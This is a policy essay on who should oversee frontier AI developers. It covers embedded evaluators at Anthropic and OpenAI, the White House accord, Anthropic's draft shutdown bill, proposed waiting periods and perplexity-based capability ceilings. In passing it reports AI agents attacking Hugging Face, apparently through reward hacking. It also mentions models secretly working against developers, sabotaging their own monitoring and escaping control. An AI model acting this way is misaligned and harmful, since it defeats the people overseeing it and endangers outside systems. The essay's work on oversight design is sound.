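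Without METR, readers would have known that Anthropic considered the risk very low but not how weak part of its argument was. METR later disagreed about whether the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, a question closer to Anthropic's overall judgement. Anthropic did not have to accept METR's view, and it kept its own conclusion.

METR's longer investigation may have influenced Anthropic's decision to declare in November that it had met this threshold. But the planned share sale gave the company a separate reason to disclose, so the timing alone does not show that METR changed the company's judgement.

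### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to admit embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's. These evaluators can notice problems nobody thought to ask about, whereas a reviewer normally answers the company's question using documents the company selected.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement, with the evaluator METR, on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that evaluators, who may also work for other developers,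 could leak the architecture, but it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are strong as written, but because of the redactions in METR's November assessment, readers have to trust METR's account of what the best evidence showed.

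Most of Anthropic's other reviewers have much less freedom. The company is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

METR is at the third level, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the first. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. A first-level reviewer may improve a report, but the public cannot rely on that reviewer to expose a serious disagreement, because Anthropic can refuse permission to publish.

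Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with bank examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks because the bank knows its own risks best. It admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a regulator that the bank does not choose and that can give the bank orders. Anthropic chose METR, which has no authority over the company.

### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI took longer and offered less. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

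| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI's intentions | It can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The first assessment covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally |
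| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "deep access", including source code, training data and unfinished models, which earlier testers could rarely see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, compared with the three days it had to test Astra. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying.

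But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

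If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. That could deter the employees an outside assessor most needs to hear from. A researcher who thinks a manager has ignored a danger may not want the company to know about the meeting. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that the industry has no standard for these arrangements yet, and that it expects to deepen them over time.

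OpenAI can also withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

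EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale worry the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. The limits matter more if Apollo finds nothing, because the problem may be in records it did not see. If it finds a model sabotaging its own monitoring in the records it does see, that will be strong evidence of a problem.

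The limit on what Transluce can publish may be a bigger problem. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but it could not tell the public if that model behaved as badly as GPT-6.1 Astra. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a useful safeguard because directors can overrule the chief executive, and Transluce can take a dispute directly to them.

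Financial dependence seems to be a smaller problem than it was for Gujarat's pollution auditors. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and workspace. METR's practice has been to refuse payment from developers for evaluations, although it accepts free access and computing credits. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

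Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is harder to class as independent. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion before Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may still make OpenAI's models safer, but helping OpenAI fix its models is different from telling the public whether OpenAI has judged them correctly.

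Even an unpaid assessor depends on the developer for access. Transluce hopes to begin a broader assessment in early 2027, but the details are not final, and an assessor in that position may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors, so neither has adopted the random assignment of auditors that was part of Gujarat's reform.

### Pledges at the White House and in Seoul

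The White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, both mentioned in news reports, are the same document. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* gives the second name as the accord's subtitle. President Trump unveiled the one-page text on 29 September 2026. The company signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

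The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor what their models can do, and give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same safeguards. A committee of independent directors will receive reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The outside assessment could be a real improvement at companies that have shared little so far. But the accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own. It also sets no thresholds. The agreement is voluntary, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting and did not sign,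 although Microsoft has its own safety framework.

In an earlier pledge, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, the UK government announced. The White House accord's four layers include no such promise. But the Seoul companies also judged for themselves whether they had reduced the risks enough, and nobody could penalise them for falling short. By Gallagher's account, xAI published a reasonably complete framework six months after the deadline it had set itself.

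Voluntary pledges can still lead to action. Amodei cites the accord in support of his proposal for embedded evaluators, and OpenAI said its four assessments would help it meet the accord's terms. Mowshowitz thinks the assessments may well do so, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September. Under the accord, OpenAI needs only an independent evaluator, so it can comply without giving anyone employee-level access.

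## Who should have the power to stop a developer?

In June 2026 the US government used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to suspend two of its models. According to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access ended on 12 June and returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions. So Washington can already stop a developer, at least sometimes. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls the episode ad hoc and would prefer a formal power that a company could quickly challenge in court.

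Anthropic and OpenAI have each proposed something more formal, and others have asked judges to step in. The proposals give the main decisions to different people:

| | Who sets the line | Who rules that a model has crossed it | Who can stop the model | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | Congress, with some updating by an agency | An outside evaluator, whose report the agency reviews | The agency, directly or through a court | A court, on a fast track |
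| Anthropic's October draft bill | Congress | An outside evaluator, then the Commerce Department | A federal judge in Washington | Normally the D.C. Circuit |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Developers, by agreement | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Lawsuits | A judge, applying existing law | The same judge | The same judge | A higher court |

### A trigger written into law

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. Amodei proposes that outsiders test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under this proposal, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

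The framework Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay includes several options for limiting that power. The agency might have to ask a court for every order, or it might be allowed to act only on listed grounds, such as an evaluator having too little access or finding a significant risk of catastrophe, rather than on its own view of the danger.

By October Anthropic had turned the framework into a draft bill and shown it to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained a copy, and Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) quotes its report. The bill would let the government block a model only if there was a "foreseeable, imminent risk" that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's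 control. The list omits automated research, so Anthropic's declaration in November that it had met its own threshold for automated research would not by itself have allowed the government to act.

Anthropic's proposed bill would require an evaluator who found an imminent risk to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend it, although Anthropic says the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. It is unclear how to reconcile those two statements.

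The trigger specifies how bad the harm must be and how soon, but apparently not how likely. Suppose one model will almost certainly help someone injure 60 people next week, while another has a 1% chance of killing a million people within the next five years. The second model's expected toll is 10,000 deaths, but only the first clearly meets the test. International lawyers have the same difficulty with imminent attacks.

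Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to critics that the figures come from California law. They do, but that law, SB 53, uses them to define the risks a company must assess and disclose. The draft also uses them to limit when the government may intervene. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that officials would have to establish that the threat was imminent and that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would also have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, according to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy expert quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Calvin thinks the bill would probably make it harder to restrict a frontier model than it is now.

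The trigger might miss an attack like the one on Hugging Face. thezvi argues that this attack would have triggered nothing, since it killed nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage. That goes a little too far, because the draft covers the risk of harm, so officials would not have to wait for deaths. Cimino also says developers would have to report a model that broke out and got into outside systems. But to stop the model, the government would have had to persuade a judge that a much worse attack was about to happen.

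There is still a good case for a clear trigger. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, also quoted by thezvi, points out that a president who disliked an AI company could easily abuse a broad shutdown power. Anthropic has reason to worry about this after its dispute with the Pentagon. A written test gives a judge a standard for assessing the government's evidence. A vague power can also be used as a threat, and a company that gives in to the threat has no order to appeal.

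But a high bar is only one protection against abuse. Anthropic's June framework also suggests letting the agency act at once when a catastrophe is imminent, with its order lapsing after a set period unless a court upholds it. Equally capable models would be held to the same standards, whoever made them. These rules would shorten or prevent wrongful orders without making justified ones as hard to get as a high bar would. Cimino accepts that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used when it's needed".

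### A company drafting rules for its own regulator

Some critics object to who wrote the draft as well as to its contents. They fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. Officials may depend on companies for information, staff or the text of a law, so capture can happen without bribery.

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warn that a weak federal law written by the industry could block stronger state laws. They point to 2019, when calls to ban police use of facial recognition grew and several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and said they supported it. Washington state eventually passed a Microsoft-backed law that relied on optional audits instead of the ban many campaigners had wanted.

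Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June the company had said that Congress should do this only if federal law at least matched the strongest measures in the company's framework, and thezvi considers the draft weaker than the framework. Cimino answered that Anthropic would revise this part, and that the draft already preserved state liability law. By the end of November, according to thezvi, Amodei had written that a federal bill should "primarily" be a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas.

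The evaluators are another weak point. Developers could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the result, and Bullock notes that the government would register them but not license them. He expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, the problem Gujarat had before its reform. A rival House proposal, the Great American AI Act, would have the director of CAISI license evaluators, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The evaluators would assess whether a developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer obeyed the law. But in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought that draft, as written, would do more harm than good because it would override too many state laws.

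Anthropic can reply that somebody has to write a first draft, and that a company knows things about its models that congressional staff do not. Bullock gives Anthropic some credit for proposing more than other frontier developers have. The bill isn't bad just because Anthropic wrote it. But under the draft, the government would have to meet a higher standard of proof than Anthropic set for itself in April, when it withheld Mythos Preview without having to convince a judge that no milder measure would work.

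### A speed limit

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a simpler rule for AI that helps to build its own successor. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Like Anthropic's own 14-day version, the rule would apply without anyone first having to show that the model was dangerous.

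A fixed wait slows developers more as AI speeds up their research. Suppose a company cannot start building a new model until it can use the last one. If building takes 300 days, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle to 360 days and cuts the company's speed by about 17%. If AI shortens the building time to 30 days, the same wait lengthens the cycle to 90 days and cuts the speed by two-thirds. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep working with older models during the wait.

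The wait also gives outsiders time to investigate. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, or 77 days, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Somebody would still have to decide what "much more capable" means, and a developer might try to avoid the wait by making many improvements, each just too small to trigger it.

Amodei would also like an agency such as CAISI to set capability thresholds. A company could not train or deploy a model past a threshold without matching improvements in safety. This would take the job of setting thresholds away from developers, which no law in force does, but Amodei gives no values for them. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further by permanently banning superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Someone would still have to decide which models the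 ban covered.

### An agreed ceiling

OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement among developers. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman added that the limits should rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They argue that even an AI that shares human values could get out of human control if its intelligence went too far beyond what people understand.

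The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage it was not trained on. Perplexity is low if the model usually gives the correct token a high probability. A perplexity of 2 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as if there were two equally likely tokens.

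In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives the logarithm of this number for several models. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a drop from about 2.7 equally likely tokens to 2.2. Pachocki favors the measure because it has stayed useful while ordinary tests keep becoming too easy. He concedes that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. This is a serious problem for a safety limit, because whoever set it would be guessing which abilities would appear beyond it.

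On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, objected that perplexity reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning afterwards can make a model far more capable without changing the score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic uses to score overall ability:

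| Model | Pretraining loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability score (higher means more capable) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the score. They might also rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to earn reward in ways nobody intended. Redwood Research thought OpenAI's agents were doing this when they attacked Hugging Face.

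These objections would rule out a limit based on perplexity alone, but OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other evaluations. Kaplan's list includes tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, embedded auditors and a wait before internal use. The two companies disagree more about which shared measure to trust than about whether one is needed, and each has a commercial interest in which is chosen.

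Other fixed numbers also become outdated. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less computation than SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, and some with much less.

A better measure would not settle who enforces the ceiling. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it or what would happen if one did not. OpenAI's perplexity figures also come from its private code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them. Altman and Brockman write that society should decide how far AI may surpass people, but their essay gives governments no specific role. OpenAI had published a separate blueprint for federal law in June, which Khan (2026) examines provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. An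 agreement might reassure a developer that its rivals are slowing down too, but only if somebody can check that they are.

### A standards body, or a judge

Demis Hassabis, who stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in 2026, has been working on a body that could do some of this checking. Industry and government would set it up together to write safety standards. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, argues that companies would have too much influence over how such a body is run, funded and organised. She thinks companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts. She also asks whether US competition law would let the largest developers agree to restrict what they produce.

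The nuclear industry's INPO suggests that industry inspectors can be strict, but shared accident costs and a powerful regulator reinforced its work. Hassabis's body would probably need similar support. If joining were voluntary and nobody could punish a member, it might achieve as little as the chemical industry's early code.

Courts can already stop a company without its agreement. Eight states suing OpenAI want a court to bar it from further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards, thezvi reports. They also want OpenAI barred from creating models that can improve themselves until it can ensure that those models share human values. In November the campaign group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued five developers in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against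 unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger.

A judge can force a company to hand over documents and must listen to both sides, which makes a court more open than any safety committee. But a judge has to wait for somebody to sue. Laws on unfair business practices also don't specify an acceptable chance of catastrophe, so the judge would have to choose one while deciding the case. Two courts have already reached opposite conclusions about Anthropic and the Pentagon. Calvin warns that Anthropic's draft would also remove some of state courts' current power to order a halt.

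### The government's own stake

Most of these proposals assume that the government is a more neutral judge than a developer. The government doesn't sell AI models, but it has its own interests. For example, the Pentagon wanted Claude with fewer restrictions. AI investment is also important to the economy, and the Trump administration has relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders meant to sustain the boom, CNA reports.

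Elections may also influence politicians' decisions about whether to stop a model. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* that leading AI companies had put at least $55.7 million into the 2026 midterm campaigns by the autumn. Politicians who depend on that money may hesitate to stop a donor's model, and those facing frightened voters may want to stop one on weak evidence.

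The government's position has also changed quickly. Bullock writes that after months of dismissing such risks, officials took them much more seriously once Anthropic announced Mythos in April. That looks like a sensible response to new evidence, but the changes in the autumn are harder to explain that way. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". About two weeks later Trump unveiled the White House accord on AI safety. In early November, according to Reuters, he said he did not mind guardrails, but on 19 November Bloomberg reported him telling foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". A company could hardly plan a two-year research programme around a threshold that changed this often.

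An independent agency would be steadier, but a president may be able to control it. Brennan and colleagues note that the Trump administration fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, who then sued. Lack of expertise is another problem. An executive order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before they share it with other trusted partners. Ramos thinks the government would need far more skilled staff to use so short a period well.

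None of this makes the developer a better judge. A developer's commercial interests mostly favour going ahead, while a government has competing interests because it is also responsible for public health, policing and the power grid. Voters can also remove a government, and courts can demand its reasons, as Judge Lin did. Still, the comparison suggests that moving all of a developer's powers to one minister would leave the decision with someone who also has a stake in it.

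### One body or several

A single agency could act quickly, and everyone would know whom to blame. It would also avoid the failure at Boeing, where officials making one decision never learned a fact that people making another already knew. But if the agency were captured or politically controlled, all of its decisions would be compromised. An agency that both sets the risk threshold and decides whether a developer has crossed it could also quietly move the threshold to avoid an awkward ruling, just as a developer can.

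How the decisions are divided matters as much as whether they are. Suppose an evaluator, an agency and a judge are each right about nine models in ten, and that their mistakes are unrelated:

| | Dangerous models that stay blocked | Safe models that stay blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The agency decides alone | 90% | 10% |
| All three must agree to a halt | 73% | 0.1% |
| The evaluator or the agency can order a short halt, and the judge decides whether it continues | 89% | 2% |

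Anthropic's draft resembles the second row. It protects companies very well, but more than a quarter of the dangerous models get through because any one of the three can prevent a halt. The third arrangement blocks almost as many dangerous models as the agency alone and makes far fewer lasting mistakes about safe ones, though 19% of safe models face a short delay. In practice, the three would make some of the same mistakes, since the judge and the agency would both rely heavily on the evaluator's evidence. If they always made the same mistakes, every row would show 90% and 10%, so it would help if the agency could run some tests of its own.

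Setting the risk threshold is the decision that most needs someone other than the developer. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that society should decide through democratic deliberation how much harm to human life it will accept, and that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over that decision. A legislature could set the threshold in public, and an agency could turn it into tests and update them as models change. The developer's knowledge would still be essential for measuring its model, and the developer should remain free to stop the model at any time without permission.

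Both developers and the people a model could endanger should be able to challenge a regulator's decision. Anthropic's framework lets a developer challenge an order in court, which protects the developer if the regulator is too strict. But people have more to fear from a lenient regulator if they live near a laboratory or power station that a model might help someone attack. They would need a way to make the regulator explain, to a judge if necessary, why it let the model go ahead.
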